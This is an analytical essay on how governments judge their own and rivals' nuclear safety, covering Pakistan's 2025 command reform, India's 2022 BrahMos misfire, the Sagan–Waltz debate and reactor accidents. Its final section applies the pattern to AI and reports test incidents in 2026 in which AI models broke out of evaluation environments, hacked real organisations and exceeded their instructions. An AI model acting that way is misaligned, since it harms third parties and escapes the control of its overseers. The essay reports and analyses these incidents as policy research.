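American opinion of Pakistan's nuclear security has moved back and forth. Kristensen and colleagues describe a shift from confidence to concern over the past decade and a half, which they attribute mainly to Pakistan's short-range weapons. In October 2022 President Joe Biden called Pakistan one of the world's most dangerous nations, citing a lack of "cohesion" in its nuclear arrangements. Pakistan protested strongly. Yet the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had reported in 2018 that Islamabad was improving its nuclear security and knew about the threat from extremists. The agency has voiced no public concern since, perhaps because it thinks better of Pakistan's security or only because it has changed what it chooses to publish.

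### A general for the strategic forces

In August 2025 Pakistan's foreign ministry described the country as a responsible nuclear state with an "elaborate command and control structure under full civilian control" (*Statement by the Spokesperson*, 2025). This was formally true, since a civilian chaired the National Command Authority, but generals ran the organisation that held the weapons. Three months later Parliament made the claim of civilian control harder to defend.

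In November 2025 the 27th Constitutional Amendment abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee and made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, head of all the armed forces. It also created the post of Commander of the National Strategic Command, to bring the nuclear forces of the army, navy and air force under one headquarters. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif appointed General Syed Aamer Raza to the post in July 2026. Dawn's *President approves Nishan-i-Imtiaz for new strategic command chief* (2026) reports that the prime minister chooses the commander from among serving army generals on the army chief's recommendation, and that the National Command Authority keeps the final say over nuclear use.

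Observers disagree about what Pakistan's command reform means in practice. The main worry in Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) is the power of one man, who gains full command of the Strategic Plans Division. The Indian news site StratNews Global reports talk that the National Command Authority will only receive information while the new commander exercises operational control. *Pakistan Military Restructure Puts Nuclear Command Under Tight Control*, from the Indian outlet The Quint, notes that Raza had never served in the Strategic Plans Division or the army's nuclear command. A Pakistani defence of the reform on the website South Asian Voices argues that a single chain of command reduces the risk of escalation caused by divisions between the services.

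The defenders have a good point that a force with one headquarters is less likely to receive contradictory orders. The reform does less to prevent unauthorised use. When the Soviet Union kept its warheads in separate custody, a rogue missile officer would have needed help from another service. Pakistan has moved towards placing custody and use under one army chain of command. The remaining checks, such as codes and rules requiring two people, may be sound, but they all now depend more heavily on the loyalty of a few generals, which is a concern in a country whose generals have repeatedly seized power.

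### The missile that landed at Mian Channu

India has also given grounds for worry. During an inspection on the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian air force unit accidentally launched a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India had developed with Russia. It flew 124 kilometres through Pakistani airspace at about 40,000 feet and came down near Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and hurt nobody. The BrahMos is a conventional weapon, but a Pakistani radar operator could not have known what an incoming missile carried.

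India did not acknowledge the launch until 11 March, after Pakistan had announced it. The defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction". On 15 March, six days after the accident, the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, expressed regret to Parliament and promised an inquiry. Before the inquiry had found the cause, he assured members that the missile system was "very reliable and safe" and its safety procedures "of the highest order" (Rediff's *India's missile system highly safe, secure* (2022)).

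The inquiry blamed departures from standard procedure by three officers rather than a malfunction (Janes 2022). The government dismissed the officers in August. According to Firstpost's *IAF officer approaches Delhi High Court against defence ministry, Air Force Chief*, they had failed to ensure that the connectors that ready the missiles for combat were disconnected. One of them, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal, saying that he had followed the rules and had been trained only in maintenance, while the accident was an operational matter. If that was true, the fault lay partly with whoever had given him the task.

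The government described the accident in much graver terms in court than in Parliament, where it had called its safety procedures excellent. Its lawyer told the Delhi High Court that India had "stood embarrassed" before the world and that the launch, which breached those procedures, could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* (2023). The lawyer was defending the dismissals, so he had a reason to stress the danger, just as Singh had a reason to play it down.

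Pakistan's official reaction mixed good questions with an unsupported suspicion. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs demanded a joint investigation in *Indian official acceptance of "Accidental Firing" of Missile* (2022). Business Recorder's *Pakistan demands joint probe with India over 'accidental missile fire'* (2022) gives a longer list of questions, including why India had not warned Pakistan at once, why the missile had not destroyed itself, and whether Indian crews kept missiles primed for launch during routine maintenance. The inquiry's finding about the connectors suggests that at least some missiles were close to ready. But the ministry also asked whether India's armed forces or "some rogue elements" had handled the missile, and no evidence has emerged that rogue elements were involved. The foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, rejected Singh's statement as "incomplete and insufficient",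 according to Udayavani's *Pakistan rejects India's response to accidental missile launch; demands joint probe*. India never agreed to a joint investigation.

The danger ended because Pakistan showed restraint and the missile hit nothing important. Pakistan did not fire back, according to the Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*. No Indian safeguard helped once the missile had left its launcher, so by the test for near misses this one counts against the Indian system. Existing agreements did not help either. The two governments had agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests and in 2007 to tell each other about accidents involving nuclear weapons, but neither agreement covered an unarmed cruise missile.

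### Accusations after the fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed a group based in Pakistan, which denied involvement, and the two countries struck each other with missiles, drones and aircraft from 6 to 10 May. Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call the fighting the worst direct violence between them since 1999. American officials became especially worried when India hit the Nur Khan air base on 10 May, because it lies near the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division. Videos also showed an explosion at the Kirana Hills, a site with old links to the nuclear programme. An Indian air marshal said that the air force had not targeted the site and did not know what was there. If he was right, not knowing where the other side keeps its weapons is a danger, since an air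 force cannot reliably avoid something it has not located.

Pakistan's prime minister reportedly called a meeting of the National Command Authority on the same day, but the defence minister then said it never took place. Both Pakistani scholars who have since written about the crisis treat the report as important, but they draw different lessons from it. Akhtar (2026), in *Stability under Pressure*, agrees that no meeting took place and presents the outcome as a sign of restraint. Tasleem (2026), in *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan*, thinks the meeting itself matters less than the public discussion of a nuclear command body in the middle of a war. She also points out that India could have mistaken any Pakistani missile, even one with a conventional warhead, for the start of a nuclear attack.

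After the fighting, Pakistan created an Army Rocket Force Command for conventional long-range strikes, separate from its nuclear forces. According to the article on South Asian Voices, this separation makes escalation easier to control. It should reduce confusion inside Pakistan. But it will help with Tasleem's problem only if Indian officers can tell from a radar track which command launched a missile, and there is no public evidence that they can.

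On 15 May Singh, the minister who had vouched for India's missiles in 2022, told soldiers in Srinagar that Pakistan was an "irresponsible and rogue nation" and asked whether nuclear weapons were safe in its hands. He wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear material, to supervise them (*India calls for IAEA oversight of Pakistan’s nuclear weapons*, Cyprus Mail, 2025). The agency has no power to supervise any country's weapons, and India would not have accepted such supervision of its own. Pakistan's foreign ministry replied that the IAEA should worry instead about repeated thefts of nuclear and radioactive material in India, Dawn reported. *Pakistan holds up mirror to India over N-oversight call* (Yousaf, 2025) describes the ministry's list of incidents. Thefts of radioactive material are a security failure, but most such material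 cannot be used in a nuclear bomb, so they show little about how well India guards its warheads.

In August, Indian media reported that Munir had told a dinner in Florida that if Pakistan was going down, it would "take half the world down with us". The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Pakistan's Army Chief Sparks Alarm with Nuclear Threats on U.S. Soil* notes that the excerpts Pakistani officials shared did not contain the remark. India's foreign ministry said the remark reinforced "well-held doubts about the integrity of nuclear command and control" in a state whose army, it said, worked with terrorists (the full text is in StratNews Global's *Nuclear Sabre-Rattling*). Pakistan responded by claiming full civilian control.

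A threat by the head of the army suggests what Pakistan's leaders might choose to do, but it doesn't show that anybody could use a weapon without their permission. The ministry's stronger point was about the army's links with militants, because officers who sympathise with an armed group might help it enter a depot. India has long had grounds to complain of such links, but it has not produced evidence that they reach the people guarding the warheads. Kristensen and colleagues warn that Indian statements about Pakistan's weapons are often politically motivated, and the same caution applies to Pakistani statements about India's.

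### Gusterson's double standard

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who spent years studying American weapon scientists, thinks that Western fears about countries like Pakistan reveal a prejudice. *A Double Standard on Nuclear Weapons?* (Gusterson 2006) describes a "nuclear orientalism" that divides the world into nations that can be trusted with the bomb and nations that cannot. The term adapts Edward Said's account of how Western writers portrayed the East as the West's opposite, impulsive rather than rational. Gusterson found the attitude among liberals as well as conservatives. After the 1998 tests, for example, David Albright, a liberal arms control specialist, doubted that India and Pakistan could keep a conventional conflict from "accidentally slipping into a nuclear exchange".

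Gusterson goes through the usual arguments against proliferation and argues that each also applies to the United States. Critics said that South Asian deterrence would be unstable because missiles there need only minutes to reach their targets, while American and Soviet ones needed half an hour. He answers that submarine missiles off the coast and American Jupiter missiles near the Soviet Union needed much less than half an hour. Accurate missiles with several warheads each also gave both superpowers a reason to fire first, before their own missiles were destroyed. He concludes that the supposed contrast between a stable West and an unstable South Asia seems backwards.

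He compares safety records in the same way. He answers the charge that poorer countries lack the technical skill to keep nuclear weapons safe by citing the American history of crashed bombers, lost bombs and false alarms. That history, he finds, does not support a comforting contrast between "us" and "them". His case is strong by that measure. No reported Pakistani or Indian accident has come as close to a nuclear explosion as the one at Goldsboro, and neither country has spent years keeping armed bombers in the air. In a 2017 talk at Harvard, published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, he added that an American president can order a nuclear strike alone, a power no American would find reassuring in a foreign leader. In Pakistan, a committee makes that decision, at least on paper.

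The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the American record is long, and engineers and auditors exposed much of it, while Pakistan and India publish almost nothing about accidents with their warheads. A shorter and more secret record will look cleaner even if the weapons are no safer. Second, American accidents show that Americans were overconfident about their own weapons, but not that they were wrong about Pakistan's. There is a double standard only if Americans judged similar evidence differently, and the evidence about Pakistan included a scientist's meeting with bin Laden, which has no American equivalent.

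Gusterson is more convincing about tone. American officials paid to protect Russian material that thieves had actually stolen, yet they rarely described Russians as too immature to own the bomb. He also quotes Kenneth Adelman, a Reagan official, fearing that "some miserable Third World country" would use nuclear weapons out of "incivility". Better locks and fences could not answer that judgement about character. India has since adopted the same language. The War Prevention Initiative, a peace research organisation, observes that Americans portray India as a country in need of watching, while India presents itself as a rational democracy like the United States and Pakistan as politically immature. Singh's phrase "rogue nation" fits this pattern.

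### Are newer arsenals riskier?

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), a debate with the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz, Scott Sagan expected new nuclear states to have the organisational faults he had found in the US Strategic Air Command, along with some extra handicaps. They have less money for safety devices and few or no nuclear tests to prove that they work. Many build their weapons in secret, which shuts out critics. Neighbours have only minutes of warning of an attack, and armies that interfere in politics may escape civilian supervision. This argument does not depend on national character or on whether the people concerned are rational, since Sagan had reached similar conclusions about Americans.

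He later found an Indian example from January 2001, when senior officials were inspecting a missile plant in Hyderabad. One of them pressed the start button of an anti-tank missile whose circuits someone had left connected, and the missile killed a quality-control officer. The BrahMos that flew into Pakistan in 2022 was also launched during an inspection because its circuits were connected. Neither weapon was nuclear, but armed forces bring many of the same habits to handling nuclear and conventional weapons.

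Waltz thought that nuclear weapons made governments careful, and that the superpowers' troubles came from the size and readiness of their forces. In his view, Pakistan or India needed only a few weapons that could survive an attack, and could guard them closely. Jordan Seng, a political scientist, built on this in a 1997 article, arguing that small nuclear states could protect their weapons by hiding them, so they would not need to keep them ready to fire within minutes or give junior officers the power to use them. He added that with fewer weapons, these states would have fewer people to vet, and leaders could know the custodians personally. Peter Feaver replied that small states would still face the always/never problem, because a government that fears losing its few weapons will want them ready to use.

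Arithmetic favours Waltz and Seng on ordinary accidents. If each weapon carries a yearly accident risk *r*, an arsenal of *N* weapons has a total risk of about *N* × *r*. The United States had about 31,000 warheads at its peak in 1967, and Pakistan has about 170. Each Pakistani warhead would therefore need about 180 times the accident risk of an American one in 1967 for the two totals to match. But a coup, or an order to disperse in a crisis, can affect most of an arsenal at once, so the risk from such events does not shrink in proportion to the number of weapons. The clean record since 1998 is too short to settle the question.

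Much of Seng's argument rests on how a state keeps its weapons rather than on how recently it acquired them. The argument fit South Asia fairly well while both countries stored warheads apart from their missiles, but the safety advantage of that practice is shrinking. Pakistan's battlefield missiles would need their warheads early in a war, and Kristensen and colleagues think its stockpile could reach about 200 warheads by the late 2020s. India has sent missile submarines on patrol since 2018, and a submarine meant to retaliate must carry its warheads on board, far from any depot and in the crew's custody.

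## What the cases share, where they differ and what explains them

The evidence is fullest for five states. The table compares what their officials claimed with what outsiders later learned and what each government did.

| State | Officials on their own control | Officials on a rival's control | What the record later showed | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The Joint Chiefs called the risk of an accidental detonation "negligible" in 1958, but Sandia's engineers were less sure | McNamara guessed that Moscow spent less on safeguards, though the CIA had a report of strict storage | Bomber crashes and false alarms, but no accidental nuclear detonation | Ended armed flights, told Moscow about locks, helped Russia and mostly refused China |
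| Soviet Union and Russia | Officers insisted in the early 1990s that their depots were secure | Leaders warned in 1958 that an American pilot might go mad or misread an order | Tight custody on land at first, nuclear weapons lost at sea, false alarms | Kept bombers unarmed, later added locks and accepted American equipment |
| China | Official statements promise strict management but give no details | Scientists in 2004 saw nuclear terrorism as largely a foreign danger | Most warheads in storage, but American visitors in 1994 doubted that they were safe in an accident | Asked for American locks, and has lately raised its forces' readiness |
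| Pakistan | The foreign ministry claims "full civilian control" | The ministry asked whether "rogue elements" had fired India's stray missile | Khan's sales and a scientist's meeting with bin Laden, but no reported warhead accident | Accepted fences and sensors but not American locks |
| India | The defence minister called the missile system "very reliable and safe" | The same minister called Pakistan a "rogue nation" and questioned the safety of its weapons | An air force unit had fired a conventional missile into Pakistan by mistake | Dismissed three officers and never agreed to a joint investigation |

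### How far the pattern holds

Officials in all five states expressed confidence in their own control of their arsenals, and officials in all but China also cast doubt on a rival's. The Chinese scientists were talking about terrorists, and China's government has complained far more about American nuclear policy than about American safeguards.

Showing that the confidence was excessive is harder. The American case is the clearest, because Sandia's own reviewers found that they could not say how unsafe some weapons were. Singh vouched for India's missiles before the inquiry had found the cause of the accident, but the missile involved was conventional. Pakistan lost control of knowledge and equipment, though nobody has shown that it lost control of a warhead. Soviet and Chinese files are mostly closed. The United States looks the most overconfident, but it has also released the most documents,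 and the other governments may have been just as overconfident.

Within governments, confidence in their own arsenals was strongest among commanders such as General Power and in public statements. Carlson and Jones, who had studied the bombs' safety in detail, were less sure, and so were McNamara and Kennedy's White House staff. American suspicion of rivals rose with the missiles in Cuba, the Soviet collapse and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Yet at the height of the missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev each assumed that the other was in control of his forces. Some of the suspicion was justified, since thieves stole Russian nuclear material and Khan sold enrichment technology.

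### Real differences in practice

Governments may have doubted the safety of their rivals' arsenals because the rivals took risks that the governments themselves avoided. The Soviet complaint about American bombers fits this explanation best, since Soviet bombers seem never to have patrolled with nuclear weapons.

Because practices differ, each side can also be right that it is the more careful one if it looks only at the danger it manages better. Soviet leaders were talking about bombers, which they handled more cautiously than the Americans did. McNamara was worried about warheads in Cuba, which had no locks.

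The American view of Soviet warhead storage fits the pattern least well. McNamara assumed that Soviet safeguards were poor, although Penkovsky had described strict custody to the CIA. Thirty years later, Americans feared that warheads would go missing in the Soviet collapse. During those years, the Soviet and then the Russian military brought thousands of short-range weapons home from abroad and from the other former republics. Podvig finds it especially remarkable that they apparently did this without incident, amid political and economic turmoil and mostly before any Western help arrived, though he acknowledges that some incidents may have gone unreported.

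### Secrecy at home

Leaders may also be overconfident because nobody tells them what has gone wrong. In the best example, Eisenhower and Twining reassured Macmillan before they knew about sealed-pit bombs.

But secrecy about accidents cannot explain the whole pattern. A rival's accidents are usually even better hidden than a government's own, so ignorance of accidents should make governments too confident about both arsenals. Governments judge the two differently because they also know their own rules and procedures, while most of what they learn about a rival comes from people looking for threats.

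Soviet secrecy made this worse. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain its command procedures to the United States, although their emphasis on delay and on retaliating only after an attack might have reassured Americans. He suspects that an explanation would have failed anyway, since Americans were very sceptical of the Soviet Union's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

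India in 2022 fits this explanation worst, because the accident was public knowledge before Singh spoke and he still vouched for the missile system. Harold Brown likewise knew about NORAD's false alarm of 1979 and found it reassuring. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker helps to explain such cases in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2002). He writes that it is easier to make sure bad news reaches the boss than to decide what counts as bad news, because an organisation can gradually come to see a risky practice as normal. Brown's staff had told him about the false alarm, so more openness would not have changed his mind.

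### Readiness and reputation

A safety device can slow a commander's forces or make them less reliable, but neither problem affects an engineer responsible for safety. If this difference explains how confident people are that the weapons are safe, their confidence should depend on their jobs.

The American government in March 1958 fits this explanation best. While the Joint Chiefs were calling the risk of an inadvertent detonation negligible, George Vest, a diplomat attached to the American command in Europe, warned that accidents would become more likely as nuclear stockpiles filled Western Europe. In his letter, which the National Security Archive has published, he expected most accidents to happen outside American bases, for example when an aircraft overshot a runway, and wanted local officials to be ready. Vest was talking about accidents of all kinds and the Chiefs about nuclear detonations,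 so both could have been right. But they also had different responsibilities, since diplomats would have to explain an accident to an ally and the Chiefs had to justify keeping armed bombers ready.

An assurance that a weapon is safe is weaker evidence when the person giving it has an interest in doing so. As an invented example, suppose a president thinks a weapon equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a commander would call it safe 95 times in 100 if it were safe and 80 times in 100 if it were not. The commander's assurance should raise the president's estimate that the weapon is safe only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 per cent. If an engineer would call a safe weapon safe 90 times in 100 and an unsafe one safe only 20 times, the engineer's assurance should raise the estimate to about 82 per cent. A president should therefore ask what the person giving the assurance would have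 said if the weapon were unsafe.

Even commanders who cared only about readiness had a strong reason to prevent accidents. Carlson's study warned that the public and diplomatic reaction to an accidental detonation could lead to a "disastrous curtailment of military readiness". But admitting the risk could lead to immediate restrictions, so commanders also had a reason to play it down. Brodie still described a conflict between readiness and safety in his 1987 review for Sandia, writing that the perceived need to keep assembled weapons on alert meant that the United States could not claim "in an absolute sense" to take every action to keep them safe.

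Concern for reputation also encourages organisations to blame individuals. Dekker describes how two computer disks holding secret information went missing from Los Alamos and turned up months later behind a photocopier. The energy secretary blamed human error, and the deputy secretary said most staff were doing their jobs well but there were probably "a few bad apples". The Indian government dismissed three officers over the stray missile, and the US Air Force blamed a dead mechanic for the explosion at Damascus. Individuals may well have made mistakes in all three cases, but blaming them allows an organisation to admit an accident without questioning its procedures.

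China fits the explanation worst. Its nuclear scientists asked an American visitor for help with locks in 1982, which an institution anxious about its reputation is unlikely to do. But the scientists did not command the missile force, so they would not have had to deal with any loss of readiness the locks caused.

### Talk meant to win an argument

Officials sometimes accuse a rival of carelessness because the accusation is politically useful. If that is the motive, the accusations should follow political needs, and the accuser should do little about the danger. This explanation best fits India and Pakistan in 2025, when each government criticized the other's nuclear security but neither offered technical help or proposed a safeguard that would apply to both.

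The American programme to protect Pakistan's weapons is the hardest case to explain as an attempt to embarrass another state. Washington paid for the programme and tried to keep it out of the news. A government that only wanted to embarrass Pakistan would have publicised its fears instead of paying to protect the weapons.

The Soviet radio campaign of 1958 was propaganda, but the danger it described was real, so an accusation made as propaganda can still be true.

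### Trust in one's own people

A government may also trust its own people more than foreigners, even when both behave the same way. Gusterson's charge of a double standard is one version of this idea. Britain fits it best, although the bias there seems to have favoured one branch of the armed forces as much as the nation.

In 1966 Solly Zuckerman, the British government's chief scientific adviser, urged the defence secretary, Denis Healey, to put coded locks on Britain's nuclear weapons. The Royal Navy objected that it was "invidious" to suggest that its senior officers might disobey clear orders, according to National Archives papers that the BBC's *Newsnight* reported in 2007. Neither the Navy nor the Royal Air Force (RAF) fitted the locks. Until the RAF retired its last nuclear bombs in 1998, a crew member armed them by turning a small cylindrical key like the one for a bicycle lock. Britain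 relied on vetting, discipline and the rule that no one should handle a weapon alone.

Britain also had a military reason to leave the locks off its submarines. Since 1969 it has always had at least one missile submarine at sea, and an attack on London might kill everyone able to send a code. Each prime minister therefore writes a sealed letter telling the submarine's commander what to do if the government has been destroyed. If the missiles needed a code from London, the commander could not carry out an order to retaliate. The US Navy also went without such locks on its submarine missiles for decades.

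This reason applies much less well to the RAF's bombs, which were on air bases that a headquarters could easily reach. It also doesn't explain why the Navy took the suggestion as an insult, as the US Air Force had when Sandia's engineers offered it their "goofproofers". A lock implies only that one officer might be disloyal or have a breakdown. British officers seem to have justified the Navy's trust, but about 57 years of submarine patrols without an unauthorised launch rule out only yearly risks above about 5 per cent. If a Pakistani admiral had refused locks because his officers always obeyed orders, the British government would probably not have been reassured.

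The missile crisis fits this explanation worst, because Kennedy and Khrushchev each overestimated the other's control. Kennedy's staff had also begun putting locks on American weapons before suggesting that Moscow do the same.

Of the five explanations, the interest in readiness best accounts for states' confidence in their own arsenals, because it predicts who was confident and who was not. Secrecy helps explain why presidents and ministers so often took the commanders' word. Much of the suspicion of rivals reflects real differences, though its tone owes much to the need to win arguments. Favouritism towards one's own side is harder to establish, because secrecy has usually kept two governments from judging the same accident. Nuclear power accidents allow a better test of favouritism, since those at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl became known around the world.

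### Dismissing other people's accidents

One way people fail to learn from accidents elsewhere is called "distancing through differencing". Cook and Woods, in *Distancing Through Differencing*, studied a chemical fire during maintenance at a high-technology factory. A similar fire had already happened at one of the company's plants abroad. Staff at the factory knew about it but had decided it held no lesson for them because the people and conditions there were different. The company took safety seriously, but staff had found differences between the two plants without asking whether those differences mattered to the cause of the fire.

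This single case does not show how often people dismiss an accident that really was irrelevant, and Cook and Woods already knew about the second fire when they studied it. But Dekker describes the same habit within one organisation, where new operators broke the rules as an initiation rite. Other departments called this a "training problem", although all their own operators had once been new. He thinks organisations with very good safety records stand out because they look for what incidents have in common.

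### Three Mile Island in the Soviet Union

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Grigoriy Medvedev, a Soviet nuclear engineer who had worked at Chernobyl, was then a department head in the organisation that ran Soviet nuclear power stations. His "Chernobyl Notebook" was published in Moscow in 1989, and a translation is in American regulators' files with a letter from the Professional Reactor Operator Society (1990). Medvedev recalls that details of the accident appeared only in an information sheet for internal use. He says the top leadership got the full bad news, while lower levels got fragments that did not contradict the official line that nuclear power was completely safe.

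Officials gave the public a different account. In 1980 a member of the Academy of Sciences wrote in a popular magazine that nuclear power stations were "perfectly safe". Another official compared reactors to ordinary furnaces and their operators to stokers. Medvedev contrasts these claims with the record of the Beloyarsk plant in the Urals, where half of one reactor's fuel assemblies had melted and repairs had taken about a year.

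The Soviet response was therefore mostly concealment, which makes it a more direct test of the secrecy explanation than of distancing. Secrecy explains it only in part, because the people at the top had the information. In 1974 the physicist Anatoly Aleksandrov, a leading champion of nuclear power, answered worries about radioactive pollution by asking how much pollution a nuclear war would cause. About a year before Chernobyl he told power ministry officials that God was sparing them, since they had "not yet had a Pennsylvania", so he evidently did not think an accident like Three Mile Island could happen only in the United States.

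Medvedev also says that the staff who ran the reactors had never shared the scientists' optimism. In the American weapons programme, the commanders using the weapons were confident and the laboratory engineers had doubts. In both countries, the doubters dealt with faults and did not have to defend the programme. Medvedev wrote after Chernobyl, however, and hindsight may have sharpened his memory of his doubts.

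In early 1986 Ukraine's power minister, Vitalii Skliarov, told *Soviet Life*, a magazine that the Soviet embassy in Washington published for Americans, that the odds of a meltdown were one in 10,000 years (Rylskii 1986, *Peace and Plenty in Pripyat*). Like the early American limits on accidental detonation, the figure is ambiguous. If it applied to each reactor, a country with about forty of them should expect a meltdown every 250 years. If it applied to all of them together, the estimate was forty times more optimistic. The melted fuel at Beloyarsk had already made either estimate doubtful when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded that April.

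### Chernobyl in the West

Many Western experts said that an accident like Chernobyl could not happen in their countries, and on one important point they were right. Bowdoin College's *Chernobyl & Three Mile Island* explains that the Three Mile Island reactor stood inside a heavy containment structure, while the Soviet design had none. The Chernobyl reactor could also gain power as its cooling water boiled away, whereas most Western reactors lose power when that happens. Pointing out these differences was good engineering because they bore directly on the disaster's cause and severity.

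Some of the comparison was about national character. Years before Chernobyl, The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia's 'Three Mile Island'?* described a fire at a Soviet nuclear power station that had killed several firefighters, relying on an underground account that blamed a drunken crew. That account may have been true, and the headline at least suggested a similarity with the Pennsylvania accident. But Soviet silence had left Western readers with a rumour that matched a stereotype. Andropov's warning about a drunken American sergeant similarly matched a stereotype for his listeners.

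Some Americans noticed the double standard in 1986. Oconnor's article in the Harvard student newspaper, *It Can Happen Here*, told readers to stop pretending that Americans handled nuclear energy better than the Soviets. She thought Washington had been as secretive about Three Mile Island, and as lax about safety, as it accused Moscow of being. Her comparison went too far on the engineering, given the containment around American reactors. She had a better case on human error, since the operators at both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had misunderstood what their reactor was doing.

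The Fukushima disaster of 2011 weakened the Western reassurance. Three Japanese reactors built to American designs melted down after a tsunami despite their containment structures. In *Disowning Fukushima*, the sociologist Downer (2013) observes that official risk calculations for reactors still kept their credibility, as they had after earlier accidents. He argues that the usual accounts of the disaster were misleading and protected the wider industry. In a related discussion paper, he cautions against treating every such account as a deception, because it is often unclear what one accident implies about a different plant.

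That uncertainty makes distancing hard to recognise at the time. A sensible test is whether the cited difference removes the cause of the accident or only changes the setting. Containment passes this test for an accident in which the structure holds, but it does not stop an operator from misreading the instruments. The American official who told reporters that the Titan missile was perfectly safe cited no difference that would have kept another dropped socket from piercing a fuel tank.

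After Chernobyl, the people who ran reactors in both blocs concluded that an accident anywhere threatened them all. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members send teams to review one another's plants. American and Russian inspectors later counted the other country's missiles and warheads under arms control treaties, but those treaties gave them no right to check whether the weapons were safe.

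## What the pattern predicts for national beliefs about controlling AI

Advanced AI is a new test of the nuclear pattern because rival governments see it as both valuable and dangerous, and each has to judge how well the other controls its own systems. Loss of control here means that an AI system acts against the wishes of its developers or government and they cannot reliably stop it. If governments misjudge AI as they misjudged nuclear weapons, evidence from 2025 and 2026 should support five predictions.

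| Prediction | Nuclear evidence for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will rest their confidence on the absence of a catastrophe | American officials kept weapons that Sandia distrusted because none had ever detonated by accident | Officials act, or admit ignorance, before anything has gone badly wrong |
| A near miss will look like working safeguards at home and recklessness abroad | Harold Brown found NORAD's false alarm reassuring, while Pakistan asked whether "rogue elements" had fired India's stray missile | The side that had the accident admits failure, or its rival reports it neutrally |
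| People close to the systems will worry more than leaders | Sandia's engineers doubted bombs that the Joint Chiefs trusted | Leaders warn as loudly as their staff |
| People will judge a rival by its type of government more than by its practice | McNamara assumed that Soviet safeguards were poor, though the CIA had a report of strict storage | Opinions follow tests and records of what the rival does |
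| Rivals will share simple safety methods and withhold deeply integrated ones, and recipients will fear back doors | The idea of coded locks reached Moscow in a speech, but Pakistan refused American locks | Rivals exchange the methods they use inside their best models |

Anyone deriving these predictions in late 2026 already knows how some of them turned out, so they are a weaker test of the pattern than forecasts made in advance.

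### Tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, admitted that some of its models had left a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its rival Anthropic then searched its own records and reported three incidents on 30 July. Anthropic had told its Claude models to retrieve a hidden piece of data and said they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the tests with it. The models entered the systems of three real organisations through weak passwords and unprotected services. Two of the organisations did not know until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). In early August Meta confirmed a similar break-in, and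 in September *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

NORAD's officers took a simulation for a real attack in 1979, whereas in 2026 the models took real systems for part of a simulation.

Judged by what ended the danger, Anthropic's incidents count against its controls, because nothing cut the models off. The harm stayed small because the models carried out only the task the exercise had set, and that task was limited. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company's first search had missed it, and staff found it in August while gathering records for METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models.

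Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given models internet access in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. That is about one in five, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 per cent. The testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's generally released models carry, as testers usually do when measuring what a model can do.

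### How each side read the incidents

Anthropic took full responsibility for its incidents, suspended the tests that might reach the internet and judged its models' behaviour to be misaligned, meaning contrary to what their developers intended. The models had discounted signs that the systems were real. Anthropic did not treat the incidents as proof that its controls worked, and its response was much franker than Harold Brown's in 1979.

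Andrew Soltan, a researcher at Oxford, came closer to Brown's view. He said one breakout had happened only because the testers had turned off the guardrails, so it showed "exactly why safeguards are so vital". He was right that ordinary users do not get a model in that state. But guardrails limit what a model will do for its users, while Anthropic's failure was in the barrier between the test and the internet, which should have held no matter what the model tried.

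The first Chinese reports were neutral. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported Anthropic's account in English without criticism. Its Chinese-language report, Wu's *美公司披露3起AI模型在测试中入侵真实系统事件* (2026), was equally factual and added that the three incidents involved six test runs, four of them against the same organisation. Wu was writing for readers at home, whereas Moscow had aimed its 1958 broadcasts about American bombers almost entirely at foreigners.

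Ten days later the tone had changed. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) devoted a section to the suspicion that the companies were advertising. It quoted Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London, who said that OpenAI's warning about its model's hacking ability "conveniently serves as an ad for it". It also noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over an earlier model. The nuclear cases gave no reason to expect this reading, since nobody thought the Strategic Air Command's bomber crashes were advertising.

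China Daily's *Silicon Valley risks spurring AI on with no rein in sight* (2026) was harsher. It followed a further incident, in which OpenAI's agents entered US government websites, found credentials and went beyond their instructions. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models on 26 September. The columnist, Li Yang, described an industry "whose power is growing faster than its accountability" and blamed the race for money and market share. Li did not discuss Chinese developers, but the proposed remedies, such as independent testing and prompt disclosure, would apply to them too.

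The prediction therefore fits the rival better than the side that had the accident. Chinese commentators came to describe the incidents as reckless, though they blamed companies more than the United States. The company that has published the most about its own incidents mostly admitted failure.

### Confidence without a long record

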